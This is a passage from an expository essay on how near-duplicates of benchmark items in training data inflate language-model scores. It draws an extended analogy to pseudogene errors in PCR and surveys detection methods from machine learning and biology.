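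Over the ten passes, the model was trained on duplicates of each seen item 40 times in total, with no further training afterward. Experiments that vary the number of copies and the amount of later training suggest that both the repetition and the lack of later training make the effect larger.

### Copies and model size

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small models from scratch and inserted exact copies of multiple-choice questions at random points in the training data. They took the questions from seven benchmarks and kept 10,000 out of the training data for comparison. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

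| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of the benchmark questions in the training data raised the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by almost 16 points. Bordt and colleagues infer from this that a single copy could add as much as three points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of that model's training data.

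Larger models gained more from the same data. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest and 20 for the largest. More training data reduced the gain. Twelve copies added 18 points to the smallest model when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but nothing measurable when it trained on fifteen times the Chinchilla amount.

Experiments on machine translation found similar results at a larger scale. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens and inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation test items. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Copies that contained both the original sentence and its translation inflated the larger model's score by up to 30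 points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. The gains were much smaller on a newer, uncontaminated test set used as a control.

The effect was largest when the copies had the same layout as the test, smaller when the sentence and its translation appeared as separate texts, and small or inconsistent when only one of them appeared. Even 100 copies brought no gain for three languages that were absent from the rest of the training data. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before it can benefit from leaked translations.

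Tasks that require a long answer need more copies in the training data before scores rise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped towards the maximum.

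The change may be so abrupt because a model reproducing a memorized 400-token solution must get every token right. With a probability of 0.99 per token, it completes the solution 1.8% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰). At 0.999 per token, it succeeds 67% of the time. A multiple-choice question has no such threshold, because the model only needs to rate the correct option above the others.

The same reasoning explains why randomness in the answers reduces the gain. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the score of a model trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of uncontaminated models.

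### Exact copies and reworded ones

The small models learned little beyond the wording of the items. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models lost their advantage. Bordt and colleagues also tested a model that answered more than 97% of its contaminated questions correctly. On questions it had not seen, it scored 42.2%, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. In the formula, *q* was very high and *g* was practically zero.

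This is very different from MuSR, where *g* was as large as the gain on seen items. Model size is one likely reason. Without contamination, Schaeffer and colleagues' models solved almost none of the MATH problems, so they had little ability to connect a reworded problem with the original. Olmo 3 is at least 20 times as large and could already solve many of the mysteries. It also trained on written-out reasoning, which it could apply to other cases. The MuSR items also resemble each other closely because the same program generated them, whereas Bordt and colleagues removed similar questions from their benchmarks before the experiment.

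Exact copies can favour memorization even in larger models. In the experiment at the estimated natural rate, Qwen3 8B scored 99.2% on seen items after training on exact duplicates, but only 73.6% after training on semantic ones. Its scores on unseen items did not differ significantly between the two. Olmo 3 gained nothing on unseen items from exact duplicates and 11 points from semantic ones, but this difference was not significant either.

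### What later training removes

A model can lose what it learned from a duplicate as it trains on other text. Bordt and colleagues placed all the copies in an early part of one model's training and then continued with clean data. After training on another five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model did no better on the contaminated questions than on unseen ones, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. The new text had to be varied, since some of the advantage remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead.

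They repeated the test with a partly trained version of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Completing 13% of the remaining training then removed 87% of that gain.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an earlier update that directly remains after T steps is

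(1 − γλ)ᵀ.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, half of a weight update remains after about 23,100 steps. The learning rate changes during training, so Bordt and colleagues multiplied the factors for the individual steps. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo 7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates for the large models are indirect, but in their experiments on a small model, forgetting was faster than the formula predicts, and it also happened, more slowly, without weight decay.

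The effect of duplicates therefore depends on when they appear in training. Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies concentrated early in training raised the score sharply, but the gain soon shrank. Late copies left a larger gain at the end of training, and copies spread evenly throughout left the largest. Duplicates from the web are probably spread evenly too, because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data.

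Models can also forget less than their scores suggest. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets near the start of 25 billion tokens of additional pretraining. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both received the same post-training on data without any test items, the contaminated models scored higher again, in most cases by 2 to 4 points.

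The gaps are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test items, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly two points, and most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The pattern is credible because it repeats across models from two families.

The type of post-training affected which benchmarks showed a wider gap. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, widened the gap only on the contaminated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also widened it somewhat on the control benchmarks, GSMPlus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general from the leaked items. The gain on HumanEval is better evidence for this than the gain on GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K problems and so closely resembles the leaked items.

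In other experiments, fine-tuning reduced the effect. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that contamination inflated the scores of GPT-2, a small older model, on programming tasks, but that the effect gradually disappeared with more fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, which improved predictions of the test solutions in models that had seen fewer than 10 copies but worsened them in models that had seen more.

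These findings are compatible with those of Kocyigit and Yildirim. Fine-tuning can overwrite the solutions that a heavily contaminated small model has memorized. When a larger model has been trained on only a few copies, they may not affect the score until fine-tuning teaches the model to use what it retained.

All these experiments on forgetting used exact copies, so it is unclear how quickly a large model loses what it learned from near-duplicates. Many near-duplicates also appear too late in training for much forgetting. Olmo 3's post-training datasets contained duplicates of MBPP and CodeForces items, and the model had no further pretraining that could have diluted them.

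## Does the PCR mechanism carry over to benchmarks?

Pseudogenes and near-duplicates can both inflate a measurement. That resemblance alone does not show that the two errors behave alike, or that experience with one helps us understand the other. Philosophers of science have asked what else an analogy needs to support a conclusion.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

In an argument by analogy, we observe that two systems are alike in some respects and that one has a further feature, and we conclude that the other probably has it too. The philosopher Mary Hesse classified the features of the two systems using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features they share, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of features that nobody has yet checked in the second system. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural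 sciences*, gives one of her examples, in which someone wonders whether people live on the moon. Although the earth and moon are both spherical, the argument fails because people need air and the moon has no atmosphere.

Judging an analogy therefore requires asking which similarities matter, not just counting them. Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an absurd case from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

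Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy. The two systems must share observable features. In the better-known system, causes must connect those features to the one in question. The known differences between the systems must not include anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat partly by comparing heat to a fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat, unlike that of a fluid, can change.

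In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha argues that these requirements are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. He knew that metal points attracted laboratory electricity and suggested that they would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking this to the twelve shared properties. Bartha instead requires a clear connection in the known system between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and no critical difference in the other system that would break this connection. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion, so a difference between PCR and benchmarks may invalidate one inference but not another.

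Even a good analogy only makes a conclusion worth testing. Franklin ended his argument from the analogy between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made." For benchmarks, researchers have already run many of the relevant experiments for other reasons. This makes the test weaker, because a prediction that fits known results deserves less credit than one made before them.

### Matching the parts

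| Part | PCR | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden quantity | Number of RNA molecules from one gene | *p*, the success rate on a class of problems |
| Probe | Primers | Test items |
| Decoy | Pseudogene | Near-duplicate in the training data |
| Amplifying step | Cycles of copying | Training |
| Reading | Cq | Share of correct answers |

The analogy is weakest where it matches primers to test items. Primers start the copying, so they determine what PCR amplifies. Test items have no such role in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to all the data, whether or not the test contains anything like it. Pseudogene molecules are also in the tube during the measurement, whereas near-duplicates are only in the training data and affect the test result through the model's parameters.

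The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* notes that neutral analogies are useful in research because they suggest new hypotheses. Six features of the pseudogene error each suggest a hypothesis about benchmarks.

### Is a similar text enough?

PCR copies a sequence if the primers fit it, even if the rest of the sequence differs from the gene. A sequence that resembles the gene everywhere except at the primer sites adds little to the measured signal. If benchmarks work the same way, a training text that resembles a test item should raise the score only if it contains what a model needs to solve that item.

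The closest direct test supports this. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts nearest to the benchmark items, excluding duplicates, the scores hardly rose, and on ZebraLogic they fell.

But a large quantity of loosely related text can help. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose pretraining documents by their closeness to benchmark examples. The method embeds a sample of 10 million documents and ranks them against each of more than 14,000 benchmark examples. It scores each document based on its best rank for any example, then uses a classifier to extend the scores to the rest of the data. Models trained on the chosen documents did better on the target tasks, although even the top documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the example for which they ranked highest.

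A few of those documents may have been near-duplicates, since a similarity of 0.5 does not rule that out. More probably, the models learned something from a whole corpus of relevant text that they could not learn from a short round of fine-tuning. PCR has no equivalent, because DNA that the primers do not fit yields no product, however much of it is present. Practice on the format of a test can also raise scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks.

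The prediction therefore holds only roughly, and it risks becoming untestable. A biologist knows before the experiment that a sequence has to match at the 20 or so bases of each primer site. For a test item, the part that has to match could be the answer, the algorithm or the layout of the question. Someone who chooses among these after seeing the results can always claim that a text that raised the scores matched in the right part.

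### Does repeating the test expose the error?

Polz and Cavanaugh's replicates mostly gave the same wrong ratio. A benchmark should be just as consistent when a tester reruns it on the same model.

After Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten MuSR mysteries, it scored 86.2% on the unseen half, with a standard error of 2.2 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 91%, well above the 66.0% it scored before training. More answers per mystery would only have narrowed the interval around the higher score. A tester can get a different result by changing the sampling temperature, but that is a new measurement rather than a repeat.

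This success is only weak evidence that PCR is a good model for benchmarks, however, because any systematic error survives repetition. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high will do so every morning, and we can predict that without knowing how PCR works.

### Does the inflation stay with the duplicated items?

A pseudogene affects a PCR reading only if the primers match it. In Lyng and colleagues' work on breast cancer, genomic DNA distorted the readings for two reference genes with pseudogenes but not for two others. By analogy, near-duplicates should raise the score only on the items they duplicate.

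Some small models trained on exact copies do behave this way, but the MuSR experiment contradicts the prediction. Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on mysteries with duplicates in the training data and by just as much on those without. The reason is a critical difference, in Bartha's sense, between PCR and training. A model keeps everything it learns in one set of parameters, so an adjustment that helps with one mystery can also help with others, whereas pseudogene molecules do not turn other molecules in the tube into pseudogenes.

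The prediction could still hold if the "unseen" items had decoys after all. Bordt and colleagues found that all commonly used benchmarks contain some questions that nearly duplicate each other, or whose background text gives away the answer to another question. They removed such questions by counting how many characters must change to turn one text into the other. Spiesberger and colleagues split their benchmarks at random, so related items could have landed in both halves.

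If only some of the unseen mysteries had a near-duplicate in the seen half, the unseen half should have gained less than the seen half, but it did not. The claim that inflation stays with duplicated items therefore holds only if every MuSR mystery counts as a near-duplicate of every other. The functional definition almost allows this, since learning to solve half the mysteries was apparently enough to solve the rest. But then "near-duplicate" would mean only "problem of the same type", and the claim could never be wrong.

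Another experiment shows that gains can spread even when the model has almost no answers to learn from. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They gave each model the correct answer to only one problem. For the rest, the model answered each problem many times and was rewarded for giving its most common answer. The models then scored almost as well on the other half of MATH500 as on the half used for training. With only one correct answer to memorize, they must have learned something about how to approach the problems.

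### Is the extra score false?

When PCR copies a pseudogene along with the gene, the measured amount of the gene's RNA rises but the actual amount in the cell does not, so the whole excess is error. If the same is true of benchmarks, a model whose score rises because it trained on near-duplicates of the test questions is no better at anything than it was before.

To see what is at stake, let *p*′ be the success rate that the model really has on the class of problems after training on the duplicates. The inflation then splits into two parts:

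S − *p* = (S − *p*′) + (*p*′ − *p*).

The difference S − *p*′ is measurement error, and *p*′ − *p* is real improvement, which is always zero in PCR.

A model trained on near-duplicates of benchmark items often gains some real skill. The rise in Olmo 3's HumanEval score after training on reworded MBPP items was a little more than twice its standard error, so the model probably got better at Python. The benefits of practice can also extend to harder problems. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pretraining data with computer-generated school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems than a comparison model, and slightly better at problems that needed more steps than any in its training data. It solved one eleven-step problem optimally. The training problems were not duplicates of benchmark items,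 but the results show that repeated practice on one type of problem can teach a model more than the examples themselves.

Other gains do seem limited to the test. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that training on Arena conversations raised scores on Arena-style tests but hardly changed MMLU results. MMLU mostly tests factual knowledge, so even a real improvement in conversation might not have raised its scores. The flat TrueDetective scores after training on MuSR are also weak evidence, because TrueDetective was too hard for Olmo 3.

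The prediction is therefore doubtful as a general rule. Near-duplicates can improve a model while making its score misleading, whereas pseudogenes can only make a PCR result misleading.

### Does the bias compound?

If PCR copies a decoy slightly more efficiently than the target, the error compounds with every cycle, as it did in Polz and Cavanaugh's mixtures. The natural counterpart in benchmarks would be score inflation that accelerates as a model trains on a duplicate more often.

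More copies raise scores further, but usually with diminishing returns. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model with 350 million parameters gained 11 points from 4 copies and 51 points from 144, so the average gain per copy fell from almost 3 points to about a third of a point. Bordt and Pawelczyk later repeated the test on their larger model, which had trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. It gained about 1 point from 4 copies and 19 from 144, so the average gain per copy fell here too.

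Benchmark contamination differs from PCR partly because a score cannot exceed 100%. A model that would have scored 66% can gain at most 34 points, however many copies are in its training data, and a duplicate of an item it would have solved anyway adds nothing. In PCR, a thousand pseudogene molecules add a thousand to the count whether the gene is active or silent.

The other reason is forgetting. Polz and Cavanaugh recommend running as few PCR cycles as possible to limit bias, but training a contaminated model further on new text tends to shrink the inflation. The timing of the strongest influence also differs. In PCR, the earliest cycles have the most influence because all the later ones multiply what they produced. Bordt and Pawelczyk added a faint pattern of noise to some of a model's training data and found that data from late in training left clearer traces in the model than earlier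 data.

The closest parallel to PCR's compounding is a model reproducing a long memorized solution. A small gain in the probability of each token multiplies over the whole solution, as a decoy's small advantage multiplies over PCR cycles. But this applies only when the model has to reproduce a text almost word for word, which is not usually necessary with near-duplicates.

### Do other models look worse?

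When a pseudogene inflates the reading of a reference gene, every gene measured against that reference appears less active than it is. Benchmark scores aren't divided by a reference, but they are used to rank models, so a model whose score is inflated by near-duplicates can push others down the ranking.

Contamination can reverse the ranking of two models that would otherwise score 70% and 60%. If the weaker model's training data contains duplicates of 40% of the items, and it solves all of those but does no better on the rest, it scores 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 76%. The stronger model then ranks second, although its own score is accurate.

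If two models were equally contaminated, their ranking would stay the same, much as an equal error in the reference gene cancels out between two tissues. But the gap between their scores would shrink. If both had been trained on duplicates of the same 40% of items, the stronger model would score 82% and the weaker one 76%, reducing a 10-point lead to 6 points.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, warns that testers usually do not know how much material similar to the test each model has trained on, which threatens the validity of rankings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues demonstrated this effect by giving older and newer models the same training on such material, after which the newer models lost their lead.

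Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern among models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. In published results, versions with further training for reasoning outscored the original by an average of 27 points. The gap almost vanished after every model received the majority-vote training described above. The method also made model rankings more consistent across tests. For example, rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, were quite different before the training but largely agreed afterwards.

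Wang and Heckel conclude that the original model had looked weak because the task was unfamiliar. But their method is a round of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which many of the other versions had already received, so the original may simply have caught up. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead even after this training.

Rankings therefore offer a counterpart to the inflated reference gene. However, most of this evidence concerns familiarity with a type of task, not near-duplicates of particular items. It shows that unequal preparation distorts comparisons, but not how much of the distortion in published rankings comes from near-duplicates.

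### Before the measurement or during it

PCR amplifies the pseudogene during the measurement and leaves the rest of the RNA sample unchanged, so the laboratory can take another portion, choose better primers and get the right answer. But a model has already learned from the near-duplicates by the time anyone tests it. A better test can show what the model can do now, but not the score it would have had without the duplicates. To find that, someone has to train a second model on clean data.

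Publishing a pair of primers does not create pseudogenes, so a good pair can stay good for decades. But a good benchmark may get worse after publication because its popularity leads to duplicates, as websites reprint the items and developers write similar ones for practice.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam whose organisers keep the tasks sealed until every developer has submitted a finished model, so that nobody can tune a model to them. The organisers then run all the models under the same conditions and publish the tasks and the code. A biologist cannot keep pseudogenes out in this way, because they were in the genome long before the experiment. However, sealing the tasks does not exclude every near-duplicate, because an older problem in the training data may happen to have the same solution as a new one.

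Learning and measuring are also less separate than they used to be. Wang and Heckel train their models on the test questions as part of the evaluation. Because this training rewards the most common answer, it could strengthen an answer memorized from a duplicate as easily as one reached by reasoning. That would be closer to PCR, in which the most abundant template keeps its lead during the measurement.

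### What is the true value?

A cell contains a definite number of RNA molecules from a given gene, whatever the laboratory wants to know. The biologist still has to decide which of them to count. For Oct4, that could be all versions of the RNA or only OCT4A. After that decision, there is one correct number, and it never includes pseudogenes.

A model's skill has no such number until someone specifies the class of problems, and benchmark scores rarely come with that specification. If the class is mysteries generated by the MuSR program, Olmo 3's 20-point inflation is almost entirely real improvement. If it is reasoning about stories in general, *p*′ may hardly have changed, and the same 20 points would be almost entirely error, even though the model and its training data are the same in both cases.

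This difference matters more than the others because it affects what counts as a decoy. A pseudogene is a decoy for anyone who wants to measure the gene. A training example that resembles a test item is a decoy for someone who wants to know how the model handles unfamiliar problems, but it may be ordinary training data for someone who only needs the model to handle familiar ones.

### Is success on familiar problems enough?

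Some people doubt that performance on unfamiliar problems should matter so much. If developers could train a model on every kind of task people bring to it, users would get good answers, and few would care whether the model had generalized or had seen something similar before. This view motivates the aim of covering every common task in training, and Spiesberger and colleagues call it a fundamental objection to their project.

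Spiesberger and colleagues base their call for openness about the overlap between training and test data on standard machine learning theory, in which a test score estimates future performance only if the test items had no part in training. They argue that nobody has yet evaluated a large language model under a strict version of this rule, with open training data to prove it. If a developer doesn't keep training and test data separate, the score describes performance only on problems like those in the training data.

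How much this matters depends on how many of a user's requests are familiar, meaning that they have near-duplicates in the model's training data. A model might solve 90% of familiar problems and 40% of others. It would score 90% on a benchmark made up entirely of familiar problems. In an office where 95% of requests are familiar, it would succeed 87.5% of the time, so the score is a good guide. In a research group where only 20% are familiar, it would succeed 50% of the time, so the score is 40 points too high.

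It is hard to test whether covering known tasks could replace the ability to handle new ones, because training on enough familiar problems may itself improve performance on unfamiliar ones. In a small example of this, Bordt and Pawelczyk's model learned to solve longer mathematics problems than those it had practiced on, although the problems differed little in other ways.

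## Which tests of a model reveal the inflation?

Retraining a large language model without the duplicates would measure the inflation directly, but outsiders cannot do this and the developer would have to pay for a second training run. Most checks therefore use the finished model and compare its benchmark score with another result that the duplicates should have affected less. These comparisons fail when the duplicates have affected both results.

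### Rescoring without the known duplicates

A tester who knows which items have duplicates in the training data can drop those items and recalculate the score. This works if the list is complete, the remaining items are as hard as the dropped ones, and training on the duplicates did not help with the remaining items.

An example from drug research comes close to meeting these conditions. A ligand is a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to a protein, and its affinity is how tightly it binds. Models that predict affinity are usually trained on a database called PDBbind and tested on a benchmark called CASF. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, found close matches in PDBbind for 49% of the CASF complexes (proteins with a ligand bound to them). In the 2016 version of CASF, 144 of the 285 complexes had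 no close match. The team's own model, GEMS, had a typical error of 1.223 on the whole benchmark and 1.483 on those 144. Each unit is a factor of ten in affinity, so these errors are factors of about 17 and 30, respectively.

The 144 complexes were probably only a little harder in themselves than the benchmark as a whole. When the team removed the close matches from the training data and retrained GEMS, its errors were 1.308 on the whole benchmark and 1.367 on the 144. The retrained model did better on these unfamiliar complexes than the original, so the duplicates had not helped there. They may even have hurt, because a model can lower its training error by memorizing groups of near-identical complexes.

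With language models, the gains can spread to the items the tester keeps. The next table shows the results of the check for the models that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on exact copies of half a benchmark. The last column shows how much of the inflation disappears when the tester drops the copied half.

| Benchmark | Before training | Whole benchmark after training | Without the copied items | Inflation removed |
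|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 1% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 45.9% | 43.4% | 28% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.9% | 48.8% | 75% |

These figures assume a perfect list of duplicates. Text matching would miss most of the reworded ones. Removing every item that has a duplicate could leave nothing to score, since every MBPP item had a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. Any items left can also be harder than those removed. Easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates, so dropping the problems that have them would lower the score even of a model that had learned nothing from the duplicates.

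### Scoring by similarity to the training data

A tester can measure how close each test item is to its nearest training example and check whether accuracy falls with distance, instead of sorting items into seen and unseen. Biologists have developed this check furthest. For models of proteins and genomes, the near-duplicates are often homologous sequences, related as a pseudogene and its parent gene are.

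Models that predict a gene's activity from DNA are usually trained on some stretches of the genome and tested on others. But the genome contains many related stretches, so a gene may be in the training data and its pseudogene in the test. *Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* introduces hashFrag, a program that looks for such pairs by finding the training sequence that aligns best with each test sequence. By default, each matching base adds one point and each mismatch subtracts one, with further penalties for gaps. Two stretches of 100 bases that are 80% identical, about the average for a human pseudogene and its parent, would score at least 60. The program then sorts the test sequences into bands by score, and the tester calculates the model's accuracy in each band.

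The accuracy of the human gene activity models that the paper examined varied with the similarity between test and training sequences. Related sequences tend to behave alike, so a model can predict a test sequence's activity well from a related training sequence without having learned anything about how genes are controlled.

Researchers can also split the data from the start so that no test sequence is closely related to a training sequence. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, did this with 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or stop them growing. When they split the peptides at random, the correlation between predicted and measured potency was 0.664. When no test peptide was more than 50% identical to a training peptide, the correlation fell to about 0.51, and the share of variance in potency that the predictions explained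 fell from 44% to about 26%.

Related examples are hard to separate into training and test sets because similarity forms chains. Peptide A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C have little in common. In a dense dataset, one chain can include almost every peptide, leaving no independent test set. Lavertu and colleagues cut the chains where the links are sparse, then delete any training peptide that still resembles a test peptide. A benchmark like MuSR would present the same difficulty because one program generated all its mysteries.

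### Are the unfamiliar items simply harder?

Accuracy could also fall with distance because the unfamiliar items are harder. The Runs N' Poses benchmark includes a way to test this for co-folding models, which predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with its ligand. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 complexes that became public after September 2021, the training-data cutoff for four leading models.

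Their similarity score is the fraction of the protein's binding pocket that has a counterpart in the training complex, multiplied by SuCOS, a measure of how far the two ligands overlap in volume and in the position of their chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by half, the score is 40 out of 100. A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms are within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions, as a root-mean-square average, and the ligand's distances to the protein are also accurate.

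All four models did worse on less familiar complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that in the least familiar group, with similarities below 20, AlphaFold3 placed 28.9% of 90 ligands correctly and Protenix 21.1%. With so few ligands, each figure has a standard error of four to five points, so it is uncertain which model is better on such complexes.

To find out whether these complexes were harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which uses physical rules to fit a ligand into a protein, on 727 of the complexes. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were not unusually difficult as physical problems. However, they gave the program the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, an advantage no real user would have.

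*PoseBusters* (2023), an earlier benchmark, sorted its test proteins into three bands by how closely their sequences matched those in PDBbind. The machine-learning methods did worse on less similar proteins, while the conventional programs did not.

Škrinjar and colleagues also tested a method that copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy, especially when they judged only the ligand's position. High accuracy on familiar complexes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the physics of binding.

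Training on more data did not visibly help with the unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 was trained on more than 25,000 structures that its predecessor, Boltz-1, lacked. These made more of the test complexes familiar, but accuracy at a given level of similarity did not clearly improve. An overall average would have hidden this, since it can rise simply because more of the test has become familiar.

### What happens after retraining

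Models of affinity are small enough to retrain, so Graber and colleagues could measure the inflation directly. They called their filtered version of the database PDBbind CleanSplit. They removed a training complex if it met three conditions in comparison with a test complex:

- The proteins had nearly the same shape, with a TM score (a measure of structural similarity from 0 to 1) above 0.8.
- The ligands were similar in chemistry and position. The chemical similarity, from 0 to 1, plus one minus the distance between the aligned ligands had to exceed 0.8.
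- The measured affinities were within a factor of ten of each other.

A separate rule removed training complexes with nearly the same ligand and a similar affinity. Together, these rules excluded 4% of the training data. The team then removed another 7.8% to thin out groups of similar complexes within the training data.

After retraining, the error of Pafnucy, a well-known affinity model, rose from 1.046 to 1.484, which is equivalent to going from being off by a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. The error of a second model, GenScore, rose much less, to 1.362. The smaller training set probably does not explain these increases, because removing some of the similar complexes improved the test results of GEMS.

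A simple lookup shows how little skill the original benchmark required. The team predicted each test complex's affinity by averaging the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. The error was 1.517 with the original data, lower than that of some published neural networks, and 1.648 with the filtered data. The team also trained GEMS on only the ligands, although affinity depends on both the protein and the ligand. Its error was 1.424 with the original data and 1.572 with the filtered data.

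### Choosing the right kind of similarity

The result of a similarity check depends on the measure. AlphaFold3's developers used thresholds of 40% sequence identity for proteins and 85% similarity of chemical fingerprints for ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs of protein-ligand complexes below these thresholds even though similar ligands sat in much the same position in similar pockets. Language model developers have a comparable problem when their filters compare wording even though the relevant similarity is between solutions.

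The relevant kind of similarity also varies between tasks. *mRNABench*, a set of tests for models of messenger RNA, compares random splits with three that separate related sequences in different ways. None of the three lowered the scores on every task. Separating sequences that shared short runs of bases reduced the scores more than separating homologous ones when the task was to predict where proteins attach to RNA, but less when it was to predict a gene's function. This makes sense because the attachment sites are typically only four to seven bases long, while related genes often have related functions.

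Finding homologous sequences in both the training and test sets does not prove that a score is inflated, because separating them sometimes hardly changes it. *Training PBertKla on an Integrated Multi-Source Dataset* describes a model that predicts where cells attach a particular chemical group to proteins. The chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen true site above a randomly chosen false one was 91.3% with a random split, and 90.6% when no training sequence was more than 40% identical to a test sequence.

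A low similarity score can also miss another kind of familiarity. In Runs N' Poses, many of the successes on supposedly unfamiliar complexes involved common molecules, such as relatives of amino acids, that the models had seen in many other proteins. Without these molecules, accuracy fell more steadily as similarity to the training data decreased. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn* (2026) points out that Runs N' Poses scores the similarity of the true complex, not of the model's prediction. The benchmark therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong prediction that places the ligand exactly where a training ligand was from one that places it somewhere quite new. To separate these cases, the paper also compares each predicted position with the training data.

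A similar check for language models would need a substitute for the docking program. On CodeForces, for example, problems with duplicates tend to be easier, so accuracy would rise with the number of duplicates even without contamination. But CodeForces rates its problems by how human contestants perform, so a tester could compare a model's accuracy on problems with the same rating, some with duplicates and some without. This comparison would miss any gain that had spread equally to both groups.

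### Fresh questions to match an old test

If a benchmark's questions have leaked, researchers can write new ones of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the two sets. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, matched to the originals in number of steps, size of answer and how often people solved them. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but many of the leading models of the time showed little or no difference.

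A gap of this kind means little unless the two tests are equally hard. Suppose a model has never seen anything like either test and solves 95% of short problems and 55% of long ones. The old test contains three short problems for every long one, and the fresh test has the opposite mix:

| | Short problems | Long problems | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 75% | 25% | 85% |
| Fresh test | 25% | 75% | 65% |

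A model's score could drop by 20 points on a fresh test because the original test was contaminated or because the fresh test is harder. An easier fresh test could hide real inflation. To separate the effects of contamination and difficulty, the tester needs scores on both tests from people or from a model known to be clean. If those scores also drop by 20 points, difficulty is the likely cause. If they drop by only 5, most of the gap needs another explanation.

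The inflation is hard to isolate in practice. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released MMLU-CF, a contamination-resistant alternative to MMLU. They gathered new questions, reworded them, shuffled the answers, replaced some options with "None of the other choices", and kept half of the questions private. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 73.4%, compared with about 88% on MMLU. The 15-point gap is not an estimate of how much contamination had inflated the MMLU score, because the new questions came from different sources and an option such as "None of the other choices" can make a question harder for any model, contaminated or not.

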